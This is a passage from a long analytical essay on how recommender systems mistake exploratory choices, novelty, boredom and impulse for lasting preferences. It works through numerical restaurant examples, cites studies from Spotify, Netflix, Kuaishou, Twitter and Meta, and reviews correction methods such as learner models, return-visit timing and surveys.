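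In the treatment group, the system reserved some slots for new and rarely watched videos. Once a video had received a certain number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these slots, and only later responses counted towards the results. Compared with the control group, the treatment group had 119 percent more videos that went on to receive over 100 positive responses within a week. At thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million responses over three months, the increase was between 48 and 54 percent. The gap widened over time because creators in the treatment group made more videos that found an audience. Su and colleagues conclude that this larger pool of successful videos improves users' experience in the long run.

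These gains show that the system had been failing to recommend good videos, but they are weak evidence about whether viewers like uncertainty. Su and colleagues note that recommending less certain content often reduces engagement in the short term. Viewers could still place a large bonus on unfamiliar videos, because the system's uncertainty isn't the same as the viewer's. The system may have almost no data on a video uploaded an hour ago, while a viewer can tell within two seconds that it is another cat video.

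*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines exploration saturation as the point where more novelty no longer makes recommendations more useful to a person. It argues that this point differs between people, so giving everyone the same amount of novelty may serve some of them badly. A person can reach this point without becoming less curious. A good recommender offers its most promising unfamiliar items first, so each further one is likely to be worse, and even someone with a constant appetite for new music would eventually respond less.

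### Novelty effects

Many experiments on new features or recommendations last only a week or two, and people may use something heavily at first just because it is new. Engineers call this a novelty effect. In 2017, Microsoft researchers described a test on the home page of the web portal MSN that replaced a button leading to the Outlook.com website with one that opened a mail app. Clicks rose by 28 percent and then declined day by day. People had expected the website and clicked again when it did not appear, so the early increase came from confusion rather than interest.

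A simple model shows how much a short test can mislead. Suppose that a feature's effect on use $a$ weeks after a person first sees it is

$$\Delta(a)=\Delta_\infty+(\Delta_0-\Delta_\infty)e^{-a/h}$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the initial effect, $\Delta_\infty$ is the lasting one and $h$ sets how slowly the novelty wears off. If a feature first raises use by 12 percent, settles at 2 percent and has $h$ equal to one week, a two-week test will find an average increase of 6.3 percent, about three times the lasting effect.

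Plotting the effect over time would reveal the decline, but a holiday or a rival's new product could also cause one. Researchers can rule out these other causes by giving the feature to another random group two weeks later and comparing the two groups on the same day. Both groups face the same season and competitors, so a stronger response among the newcomers points to novelty. The Spotify experiment avoided part of the problem because both groups saw the same new row, so its novelty should largely cancel out of the comparison. The researchers could not measure the effect of seeing personalised recommendations for a long time.

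A novelty effect can arise because people try a feature to learn about it or because they enjoy the change. If they are learning, those who find the feature useful should keep using it and the others should stop. If they enjoy the change, use should fall even among people who liked the feature. Average use can decline in the same way in both cases, so researchers need to follow individuals to tell them apart.

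### Designs that would isolate directed exploration

A platform could test for an uncertainty bonus by varying how much customers know about the same restaurant. Coba, Zanker and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Users' Perception of Collaborative Explanation Styles*, did something similar in a choice experiment that varied the average rating and the number of ratings. The average influenced choices more than the number did. A delivery company could try this with real orders, without misleading anyone, by showing all customers the average rating and a random half of them the true number of ratings as well.

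Suppose two restaurants both average 4.5 stars, one from 25 ratings and the other from 400. If showing customers the number of ratings shifts first orders towards the restaurant with 25, customers are probably attracted to uncertainty, or at least to obscurity. A shift towards the other restaurant is harder to interpret, because people also take a large number of ratings as a sign of quality. The company could ask a small sample how much they expect to like each restaurant and how sure they are, as Aridor and colleagues did with films. It would need about 31,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 5 to 5.5 percent in the share of customers who try the restaurant with fewer ratings, far fewer than took part in the Spotify experiment.

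The company should also log every restaurant that appeared on the screen and randomise some of their positions. It could take neighbouring pairs with similar predicted appeal, where one prediction is more uncertain than the other, and swap their order for half of the customers. Suppose the restaurant with the more uncertain prediction gets 60 percent of the pair's orders when it comes first and 46 percent when it comes second. Averaging the log odds removes the effect of position and gives a preference of 53 percent for that restaurant. If it had always come first, the estimate would have been 60 percent.

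Neither design fully separates a wish to learn from a taste for obscure or unusual places. To separate the two, researchers can vary how long people can use what they learn, as in the proposed comparison of parents buying diapers. In the restaurant problem that Christian and colleagues studied, a visitor who has found a place worth 0.75 should keep looking if 30 nights remain but return to it if only three remain.

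A delivery company could create a similar difference by giving new customers free delivery for either two weeks or three months, chosen at random. In the first week, both groups pay the same prices and see the same restaurants, but customers with the longer offer have more reason to find a good regular place. If they try more restaurants that week, especially ones with few ratings, they are probably thinking ahead, since boredom and a love of novelty would affect both groups equally. The comparison is imperfect because people can keep ordering after their free delivery ends, which shrinks the difference, and those with the shorter offer may rush to use it. To address the second problem, researchers should compare the groups on each person's first two or three orders. They should not compare only customers who placed the same number of orders, because the offer itself affects that number.

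They should also run the test on people who already know a few restaurants. Otherwise, the retreat to familiar options that Abir and colleagues observed could hide the effect of the longer offer in a customer's first week.

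## How exploration distorts preferences inferred from engagement

Companies mostly train recommender systems on everyday clicks, views and purchases, not on experiments of this kind. When a customer chooses a restaurant she has never tried over her usual one, such a system infers that she values the new one more. But if she was exploring, she may well have expected to like it less than her usual restaurant.

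### The size of the error

Imagine that she chooses between a familiar restaurant $f$ and a new one $n$ by softmax with an uncertainty bonus. The logarithm of her odds of choosing the new one is

$$\ln\frac{P(n)}{P(f)}=\frac{(m_n-m_f)+\beta(s_n-s_f)}{\tau}$$

A system that fits softmax without the bonus multiplies these log odds by $\tau$ and treats the result as the difference in value:

$$\hat{g}=\tau\ln\frac{P(n)}{P(f)}=(m_n-m_f)+\beta(s_n-s_f)$$

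The last term is the error, which is the weight she gives to uncertainty multiplied by how much less sure she is about the new restaurant. This assumes that the system has the right $\tau$, which it could estimate from her choices among places she knows well. Data from more customers like her would not reduce the error, because their choices would all bias the estimate in the same direction.

Say she expects 4.0 stars from the familiar restaurant, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 3.6 from the new one, with a standard deviation of 0.8. With $\beta=1$ and $\tau=0.5$, the scores are 4.1 and 4.4, and she picks the new restaurant 65 percent of the time. The system infers that the new restaurant is 0.3 stars better, although she expects it to be 0.4 stars worse.

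Suppose she then eats there ten times. The meals vary, with a standard deviation of 0.8, but average the 3.6 stars she expected. Her uncertainty falls to 0.24 and the new restaurant's share of her orders falls to 37 percent, still above the 31 percent it would get without any bonus. She places about 23 orders in total to make those ten visits. A system that pools all 23 measures a share of about 44 percent and infers a deficit of 0.12 stars, less than a third of the real one.

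The 3.6 stars are only her expectation. If the restaurant turns out to deserve 4.5, the system's first guess had the right sign by luck.

### Noise, caution and boredom

The system could instead take the values from her ratings and fit the temperature to her choices. She picks a restaurant she rates 0.4 stars lower in 37 percent of those choices, and matching that rate requires a temperature of 0.77 rather than 0.5, which makes her look less consistent than she is. Given two well-known restaurants 0.4 stars apart, the system predicts that she will choose the better one 63 percent of the time, when she would actually choose it 69 percent of the time. No temperature can explain her early preference for the new restaurant, because softmax never gives a lower-valued option the higher probability.

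Researchers who study reward inference, which means working out what people want from what they do, have examined such mistakes in simulations. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proposes that fitting the temperature can partly compensate for biases the model omits, such as short-sightedness. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming softmax choice did far more damage than the biases did when the system modelled them correctly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) has a more hopeful result, showing that under mild assumptions the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. A weak bonus would do little harm in the restaurant example too. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the system would be wrong by 0.14 stars but still rank the two restaurants correctly.

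If the customer dislikes uncertainty, $\beta$ is negative and the error reverses. With $\beta=-1$, a new restaurant from which she expects 4.4 stars scores 3.6, against 3.9 for her usual one. She picks the new restaurant 35 percent of the time, and the system infers that she likes it less than her usual one. This error also lasts longer, because she rarely goes there to learn more about it. Adults in the experiment by Nussenbaum and colleagues chose the more uncertain option less than half the time. A company that corrected for a positive bonus without measuring it could therefore make its estimates worse.

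Boredom also hides how much people like something. Suppose a customer values her favourite kitchen at 4.0 and an alternative at 3.8, and normally chooses the favourite 60 percent of the time. If eating its food yesterday lowers its appeal by 0.4, she chooses it 40 percent of the time. Many customers of the Beijing lunch platform seem to have avoided repeats for this reason, so a system that treated each switch as a rejection would have marked down kitchens they liked.

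### From one misreading to a feedback loop

A recommender also acts on its estimates, which affects the data it receives next. Suppose that on 20 evenings out of 100, a platform shows the customer her favourite restaurant alongside a new one, different each time. With the numbers above, she tries 13 new restaurants. The system infers that she prefers new places and shows her one on 50 evenings, and she tries 32. Her apparent demand for novelty has more than doubled, although she chooses the same way as before.

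Dividing first orders by the number of times the app showed a new restaurant would remove the apparent growth but not the original error, since she still picks the new one 65 percent of the time. The company may not notice a problem, because orders hold up well. According to *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, designers commonly assume that more exploration is desirable as long as performance does not fall sharply.

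The customer may notice if the app keeps filling the screen with new restaurants and pushes her good finds out of sight. She loses 0.4 stars on average each time she tries a new restaurant, and she makes up that loss only by going back to the places that turn out well. Hiding those places keeps her from using what she learned.

Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity*, tested something like the first step of this loop. They built a recommender that favours videos likely to make a person curious, which they took to be videos that differ somewhat from her recent viewing but relate to things she has watched before. In a month-long experiment with 516,201 users of an Asian video platform in 2021, the recommender raised the click rate by 2.75 percentage points, the share of recommended videos that people finished by 1.97 points, and viewing time by 0.71 minutes per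 recommendation. The platform then adopted it. The researchers measured only engagement, so we can't tell from the results whether people were glad they had watched the videos. The effect on clicks was 13.8 points lower among people over 60 than among users who had not given their age.

A loop can also reduce exploration. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, describe a user who turns down an excellent recommendation because she underestimates it, learns nothing about it, and turns it down again next time. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, prove a related result for a machine that chooses for a person and sees her requests but not how much she enjoys the outcomes. If she already knows what she wants and only occasionally slips, the machine can give her whatever she requests most often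 and make a limited number of mistakes. If she is still learning and always requests what has looked best so far, the same rule can leave them both permanently stuck with the worse option. This can happen after even a single disappointing experience with the better option, because neither of them will try it again.

The company's objective can have the same effect. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows two items at a time. Everyone quite likes popular items, while a minority love niche items and the rest dislike them. If the minority is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. In their main example, two popular items already get a click 84 percent of the time, so finding a niche item that a user loves can add only a few clicks, even though she enjoys it much more. For a platform that cares about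 the long run, a policy that tries a niche item first and drops it if the user seems uninterested raised users' benefit by about 53 percent and lowered engagement by 0.12 percent.

To break these loops, a platform that mistakes trying an item for liking it should show fewer new items, and one that never tests niche items should show more. A platform cannot tell from total engagement which problem it has.

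### When later choices correct the error

In the restaurant example, most of the error disappears because the same two restaurants stay available and the customer keeps choosing between them. The system also has to give recent orders more weight than early ones, or her first few trials will keep inflating the estimate.

Yao and colleagues show that a recommender can learn a user's preferences while she is still learning them herself, provided her estimates improve fast enough. In their model, she chooses items by their expected value plus a bonus for uncertainty, which may be negative. Their algorithm's total loss over $T$ recommendations, compared with always recommending the best item, grows no faster than roughly $T^{1/2+\gamma}$. Here $\gamma$ lies between 0 and ½ and is larger if she learns slowly or gives more weight to uncertainty. The bound on average loss per recommendation shrinks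 towards zero as $T$ grows, but more and more slowly as $\gamma$ approaches ½.

Even then, learning from acceptances is slow. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a person who rejects a recommendation only if she is confident that something else is better. An acceptance means only that the item might be good, so rejections are more informative. The system needs about ten times as many recommendations to cut its chance of picking the wrong item from 10 percent to 1 percent, compared with about twice as many if it could observe her enjoyment.

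She also has to make real choices. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) shows that once a recommender is good enough for people to follow it blindly, it learns nothing more from their behaviour, and its remaining flaws persist. And she needs to be able to tell which item she enjoyed. In the model in *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026), people learn their own tastes fastest by experiencing goods separately, and bundles built around already popular goods slow this learning. A listener who hears a new artist only in playlists full of her favourites may enjoy the playlists without finding out whether she likes the artist.

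None of this helps if the items keep changing. News stories, live broadcasts and one-day offers often disappear before anyone can choose them twice. Research on "mortal" bandits studies how a learner should choose among options that expire. *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* (2019) found that algorithms earn more reward if they explore less among options that are about to vanish. A person who explored for practical reasons would do the same, so many first tries of short-lived items would suggest that she enjoys novelty or isn't thinking ahead.

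If a reader's uncertainty about every new item starts at a standard deviation of 0.8, the system will overestimate each one by 0.7 stars for as long as new items keep arriving. The error is smaller when she can generalise from similar items. After reading ten stories about cricket, she knows a good deal about what to expect from the eleventh. If that experience has cut her standard deviation to 0.4, the error is 0.3 stars. Turnover therefore causes the largest errors when new items have little in common with old ones.

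Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a community of 100 users in which ten new items arrive at each step and each user can choose an item only once. When the researchers trained recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced, users behaved more alike but were no better off. But the simulated users do not explore, and on average they know 98 percent of an item's value to them before choosing. The simulation therefore shows that a feedback loop can do harm without exploration, but not how much more harm exploration would do.

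Turnover in the items shown can also keep people's tastes from becoming extreme. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user whose interest in an item rises each time she clicks on it and falls each time she ignores it. In this model, showing the same items indefinitely drives her interests to extremes, and a recommender that predicts her interests perfectly does this faster than one that picks at random. A steadily growing supply of new items can prevent this, because the system can then limit how often it shows each one. Repeatedly showing an item would correct an estimate distorted by exploration, but it could also make tastes more extreme in people whose interests behave this way. Boredom would work against that effect, because people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, as *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*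 (2022) points out.

### Exploration and impulse

Engagement can also mislead when people know exactly what they are getting. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, the example is a guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips and hopes that the host won't refill it. Their model gives each user an impulsive side, which reacts to the item in front of her, and a thoughtful side, whose preferences they treat as her real ones. After each item, the thoughtful side wants another with probability $q$. The impulsive side makes her carry on regardless with probability $p$, which they call moreishness. If an item is worth $v$ on average and the same time is worth 1 elsewhere, the expected length of a session and her net benefit from it are

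$$L=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad U=\frac{v-1}{1-q}-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose $v=1.5$ and $q=0.9$. With no impulse ($p=0$), she watches 10 items on average and gains 5. If the platform makes its content more moreish, raising $p$ to 0.8, she watches 14 items and gains only 1. If it instead makes content that holds her considered interest for longer, raising $q$ to about 0.93 with $p$ still at zero, she also watches 14 items but gains 7. The platform cannot distinguish these two changes by average session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. In this example, that setting produces an average of 15 items per session, and she stops visiting if the content becomes any more moreish.

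The user in this model knows the average value of the content before she starts, so none of the divergence comes from exploration. Exploration and impulse also respond differently to experience. Someone who has tried a restaurant several times has little left to learn about it, but the tenth handful of chips can be as hard to resist as the first. She would also probably think a disappointing restaurant had been worth trying, whereas she may regret the chips even while eating them.

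A single visit can involve both exploration and impulse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) assumes that people decide deliberately whether to engage with something, but that impulse determines how long they stay. If so, a first click on an unfamiliar channel may be exploration, while the two hours of viewing that follow may be impulsive. A system that switches from counting clicks to measuring viewing time would then replace errors caused by exploration with errors caused by impulse.

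The best-known evidence of a gap between engagement and stated preference comes from Twitter. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the site's engagement-based ranking with a chronological list of the latest tweets from accounts people followed. In February 2023, 806 users looked at about ten tweets from each and said whether they wanted to see more like them. They rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement-based ranking increased time spent on the site.

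So the ranking did not fail for all content, and the gap in political content looks more like a result of impulse than of exploration. The tweets it selected expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other side, and regular users had probably seen plenty of both. However, Milli and colleagues did not measure what people expected from a tweet before reading it. Their question also can't separate regret from satisfied curiosity, because someone may be glad to have read one post by a stranger and still not want more like it.

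Later studies of social media point the same way. Northwestern University (2026) reports an eight-week experiment in which researchers gave each of 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds: chronological, engagement-based, or designed to diversify content. The chronological and diversified feeds exposed people to less contentious material than the engagement-based feed, and users still had a positive experience. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, a study of X (formerly Twitter) found that users replied to posts that clashed with their values, and that the feed responded by showing them more such posts. Some of those replies may have been impulsive and others considered objections, but users could write either kind without being uncertain about the post.

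### Is trying something a preference after all?

An economist could object that the system in the restaurant example has made no mistake. The customer chose a meal that would also teach her something over her usual meal, which reveals that she preferred it. If she explores sensibly, the bonus represents a real benefit, the better meals she will have later because of what she learned.

The objection is right about the first order. An estimated lead of 0.3 stars is the correct input for predicting whether she will try another restaurant she knows equally little about, and removing the bonus would make that prediction worse. She may also want to be shown the new restaurant once. But the system makes a mistake when it applies the estimate to a different choice, such as whether to put that restaurant above her favourite next month. By then she has the information, so her preference for getting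 it no longer applies.

For some people, novelty is itself the reward. The evidence on books and bandit games suggests that this is common. A diner who enjoys unfamiliar places gains from each first visit even if she will never return to the city, and a recommender that treated this enjoyment as a bias and removed it from its estimates would serve her badly. In the survey part of Li and Tuzhilin's study, 283 people rated how curious they were about 15 films, and their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the researchers' measure of curiosity. Perceived novelty did not explain the ratings, and people felt almost no curiosity about films unrelated to anything they knew. Curiosity therefore seems to be a preference that companies can measure, distinct from both attraction to novelty and a bonus that grows with uncertainty. But the survey did not ask how much people expected to like each film, so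 some of the curiosity may have been ordinary anticipation. The increase in finished videos in the experiment is a better sign that people enjoyed what they tried, although a curious viewer may also finish a mediocre video just to see how it ends.

A first order may therefore reveal a preference for information or novelty rather than for the restaurant itself. A customer who wants information needs to be able to return to the best places she finds, while one who loves novelty needs new places to try. A system that treats each first order as evidence that the customer likes that restaurant will keep recommending places to the novelty lover after they have stopped appealing to her.

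## Methods for separating trying from liking

A recommender could avoid many of these errors if it could identify which orders were trials. Order logs don't record this, so a company has to infer it from the sequence of choices, wait to see what people do later, or ask them. Platforms have tested surveys on real users, but most tests of systems that model a person's learning have used simulations.

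### Modelling the customer as a learner

One approach estimates what a customer believed at each point together with what she likes. The researcher proposes a true quality $q$ for each restaurant, a bonus weight $\beta$ and a temperature $\tau$, then simulates how much she might have enjoyed each meal in her record. The simulated meals update her beliefs, and the beliefs give a probability for her next order. The likelihood of the whole record is the average over many simulations:

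$$L(q,\beta,\tau)=E_{r\mid q}\left[\prod_t P(a_t\mid m_t,s_t;\beta,\tau)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is her order at time $t$, $r$ is the unrecorded enjoyment, and $m_t$ and $s_t$ are her expectations and uncertainty just before the order. The researcher chooses the values that maximize $L$. The structural models of detergent and diaper purchases work similarly.

The sequence of choices helps separate trying from liking because a customer's uncertainty falls with experience while her taste stays the same. In the earlier example, the new restaurant's share of orders fell from 65 percent at first to 37 percent after ten meals. With $\tau=0.5$, this means its score was 0.3 stars above the familiar restaurant's at first and 0.26 below it later. Meanwhile, the difference in her uncertainty about the two restaurants fell from 0.7 to 0.14. If $g$ is the difference in expected value, then $g+0.7\beta=0.3$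 and $g+0.14\beta=-0.26$, which gives $\beta=1$ and $g=-0.4$, the correct values.

The estimate depends on how fast she is assumed to learn. If ten meals were assumed to have removed the whole difference in uncertainty, the estimated deficit would be 0.26 stars. If she had also grown bored with the new restaurant, the model would count the boredom as learning and overestimate both the bonus and the deficit. She makes only one first choice, so the 65 percent has to be estimated from the first choices of many similar customers.

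Chan and colleagues tested how much such modelling matters, using simulated people who chose among four slot machines that paid either 1 or 0 on each play. A program estimated how often each machine paid from a person's first five choices, without seeing her payouts. When the person usually picked the machine with the best record so far, the correct model of her learning made the true rates about 63 percent more plausible than before she made any choices. A model that assumed she already knew the rates made them about 21 percent less plausible, so the program would have done better to ignore her choices. For a person with an uncertainty bonus, even the correct model made the true rates only 3 percent more plausible. The average Deliveroo customer placed about eight orders and had far more than four options, so her orders alone would reveal very little about her tastes.

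The program then overrode some of the person's requests to help her. The table shows how her total winnings over 50 rounds changed under different assumptions about how she chose.

| How the person chooses | Correct assumption | Assumes she knows the payout rates | Assumes she plans ahead almost perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 | −0.11 |
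| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | −2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | −1.53 |
| Uncertainty bonus with softmax | +2.43 | +1.28 | +0.74 |

Modelling the person as a learner can therefore backfire if she learns differently from the model. The cruder assumption that she mostly picks the option with the best record so far helped all four kinds of people. The person who switches after every loss plays poorly on her own, but she was the easiest to help because each request reveals whether her last play won. Chan and colleagues did not test real people, and they call for research into how people learn.

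An observer can also use the timing of choices to estimate how much worse one option is than another. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied a learner who always picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound. When she picks an inferior option for the last time before returning to the best one, the two bounds must be almost equal. The difference in expected value is then close to the difference in exploration bonuses, which an observer can calculate from how often she has tried each option.

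Suppose that a customer's uncertainty about a restaurant is $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ stars after $n$ meals, and that $\beta=1$. After 25 meals at her favourite restaurant and four at a rival, she orders from the rival once more and then goes back to her favourite. Before that fifth order, her uncertainty was 0.40 for the rival and 0.16 for the favourite, so she thought the favourite was at most 0.24 stars better. After it, her uncertainty about the rival fell to 0.36, so her return to the favourite implies a difference of at least 0.20, unless the fifth meal changed her mind. An observer can therefore place the difference between 0.20 and 0.24 stars without seeing any of her ratings.

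This is still only her opinion after five meals. Guo and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the error in an option's estimated value much faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the learner tries it. Their method comes close to this limit. More exploration therefore gives a better estimate, as long as the observer knows how the person explores. Someone who eats at random places for a month and then settles on the best one reveals her favourite but not how much better it is, because its quality did not affect when she stopped exploring.

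Guo and colleagues tested the method on simulated learners and on simulations based partly on battery-charging experiments. They left the case of people who choose partly at random to later work, which is a serious gap for consumer data. A customer who follows softmax may order from the worse restaurant at any time, so researchers can infer little from her last order there.

To use either method, a delivery company would need each customer's full order history, the restaurants the app showed her each time, and repeated choices among the same restaurants. A record of how the meals turned out would also help. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model of Chan and colleagues by letting the system observe which class of reward each choice produced. On a delivery app, that could mean recording whether the food arrived late, though not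 how much the customer minded.

### Giving more weight to later choices

A simpler correction is to give repeat orders more weight than first orders. In the restaurant example, the customer's first order makes the new restaurant look 0.7 stars better than she expects it to be. If each meal is a noisy signal with a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, the error falls by only about a third, to 0.47 stars, for an order she places after one meal there, and to 0.26 stars after four. For videos, the nearest equivalent to a repeat order is watching to the end, but a curious viewer may do that without enjoying the video.

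Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look instead at how soon people come back to the platform. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user quits abruptly once she no longer benefits overall. Agarwal and colleagues keep its split between impulse and considered interest, but let her rate of visits rise and fall with her experience:

$$h(t)=\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\left(a_{t'}\,\omega_1 e^{-\omega_1(t-t')}+u_{t'}\,\omega_2 e^{-\omega_2(t-t')}\right)$$

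Here $h(t)$ is the rate at time $t$, $\mu$ is her baseline rate, and the sum covers her past sessions. Each session adds an impulsive pull $a_{t'}$, which fades at rate $\omega_1$, and a pull from the session's real usefulness to her, $u_{t'}$, which fades more slowly at rate $\omega_2$. Both pulls depend on what she watched. In most of their simulations, $\omega_1$ is 4 and $\omega_2$ is 1. If time is in days and $a_{t'}$ and $u_{t'}$ are equal, the impulsive pull is four times as strong as the pull from usefulness right after the session, but a fifth as strong a day later. Visits after a longer gap are therefore better evidence of what was useful to her.

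Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data can separate the two pulls if they fade at different rates, the platform knows the features of every item, and the content of a session does not depend on the timing of the person's earlier visits. In their simulations, recommending by estimated usefulness gave people the most benefit possible, while recommending by engagement gave them roughly half as much, even when the two differed only slightly. But one experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which a real person opening an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but they have not tested the model on real users.

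The method also fails for several kinds of consumption. A reader who loved a novel won't buy it again and may not need another book for a month. Someone who opens an app every morning out of habit returns as steadily as someone who finds it useful. The model leaves out long-term addictive use, and it cannot separate impulse from considered interest if both last equally long. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) adds satiation, modelling interest as declining with extended use. In this model, a person may return less often even though the recommendations are good, and a platform that took this as a sign of poor content would replace things she likes.

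Return visits separate impulse from considered interest better than they separate trying from liking. A newcomer to a city may open a delivery app every evening for weeks because she is still looking for a good restaurant. The model would treat her visits as evidence that the earlier meals were useful to her. They were useful in that they taught her something, but she may not want any of them again.

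### Asking people

Surveys can measure liking more directly. The Chinese video company Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video, dissatisfied or uncertain (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). The question appears on about 0.5 percent of views, and people respond less than 2 percent of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

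So few answers would have had little effect in ordinary training alongside clicks and viewing times, so Li and colleagues trained a separate part of the ranking model on the answers and used it to adjust the main ranking. They tested the system for seven days in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9 percent in one and 0.5 percent in the other, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 percent, and viewing time rose by 0.6 and 0.5 percent. At least for small changes like these, the company could raise reported satisfaction without losing engagement.

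The survey question appears only after a viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. Someone who tries an unfamiliar kind of video and rejects it after three seconds is never asked, so the survey misses many of the failed trials that a correction for exploration most needs. The researchers also found that dissatisfied viewers had engaged less than usual with the video. This suggests that people answer sensibly, but the survey adds information only where answers and behaviour disagree.

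Low response can also distort the average. Suppose that 60 percent of first-time viewers like a video, but those who dislike it are three times as likely to answer. Only a third of the answers will then be positive. A company can adjust for respondents' age or past activity more easily than for a tendency to answer only when annoyed. Shorter surveys may not solve the problem. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low participation in a news recommender's weekly surveys, even though they used one question per topic. The researchers are considering whether to offer incentives.

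The wording of the question also matters. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that uses survey answers to rank short videos on Facebook. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the survey asks a random sample of viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale. Lakhani (2026), in *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement*, reports that the new model identifies what people want to see with 63.2 percent precision, up from 48.3 percent with the usual signals. Meta also reports higher engagement, retention and satisfaction.

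Someone who watches her first woodworking video out of curiosity might say it does not match her interests, although she was glad to see it. If asked whether she was satisfied, she might say yes but not want another. Asking whether she would choose another like it would come closer to measuring a lasting preference. The restaurant evidence suggests that first ratings also reflect surprise, so a company should ask again after a second or third experience.

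Developers of AI assistants also have to choose which signal to train on. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an assistant trained to earn more "love" reactions from users. Across ten versions, the score its developers predicted in advance correlated at 0.95 with the change in real users' reactions. Developers can therefore predict the reaction, but a user may love an answer because the feature is new to her and never use it again. The paper warns that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

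*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026), another Kuaishou study, aims to estimate satisfaction better without additional surveys. The method gives each video a mean score and a variance, which is larger when signals such as clicks, viewing time and likes conflict. The probability of ranking one video above another has the same formula as the probability of choosing one of two options under Thompson sampling. But the variance measures the ranking model's uncertainty, not the viewer's uncertainty before pressing play. During training, the method gives more weight to videos with conflicting signals, and in tests on the platform it agreed better with survey answers. A video that many people open but few finish may well attract curious viewers, but a misleading title would produce the same conflict.

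### Separating a recent purchase from a lasting taste

A ranking model can also allow for the fact that a recent purchase changes what someone wants next. In simple form, it could give item $j$ the score

$$u_{ijt}=\theta_{ij}+\gamma_i e^{-d_{ijt}/h}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is person $i$'s lasting taste for the item, $d_{ijt}$ is the number of days since she last had it, and $h$ sets how long the effect lasts. A negative $\gamma_i$ stands for boredom and a positive one for inertia.

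In the earlier example of boredom, the customer normally chose her favourite kitchen over an alternative 60 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of the time the day after eating its food. Without the extra term, a model fitted to equal numbers of both situations would rate the kitchens as equal. With the term, it would estimate a lasting lead of 0.2 for her favourite and a temporary penalty of 0.4. The platform could then show the alternative first the day after she ate from her favourite, and move the favourite back to the top once the penalty had faded. In Zhang's simulation of the Beijing lunch platform, a similar allowance for variety seeking accounted for a modest part of the revenue gained from better ranking.

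The two terms are hard to estimate separately because someone who ate Thai food yesterday probably likes Thai food. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, addressed a version of this problem at Netflix, using 35 days of viewing by about 2 million people. They modelled a title's appeal as the person's current taste plus a bonus if Netflix recommended it. The recommender adds some random variation to learn, so similar people see different titles. This variation helps in estimating how a recommendation affects today's choice and how today's choice affects the next one. Films and series also end, which forces people to pick something else.

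The researchers checked the model against an experiment in which they promoted different kinds of titles to eight groups of about a million people each. Its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what happened. To separate taste from exposure, they then compared people who received a recommendation for a title with average users who did not. Existing taste accounted for 51.3 percent of the difference in viewing and the basic effect of exposure for 6.8 percent. The remaining 41.9 percent arose because a recommendation had a larger effect on the people Netflix had targeted.

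Zielnicki and colleagues' model may not separate trying from liking. It calculates a viewer's current taste from everything she has watched, and the researchers were more interested in how tastes change than in dividing them into lasting and temporary parts. If she watches a documentary to find out whether she likes documentaries, the model has no term for her uncertainty. It also gives a title the same recommendation bonus for every viewer, so it cannot show who is most open to suggestions.

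Boredom wears off sooner than knowledge, so a ranking model could separate boredom from exploration with two terms: one for boredom, which fades over days, and one for curiosity, which drops after the first try and stays low. After a month without Thai food, a customer would be ready to eat it again but no longer especially curious about it. A model with only the boredom term would predict that she is as eager to eat it as she was the first time.

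### Letting people declare that they are exploring

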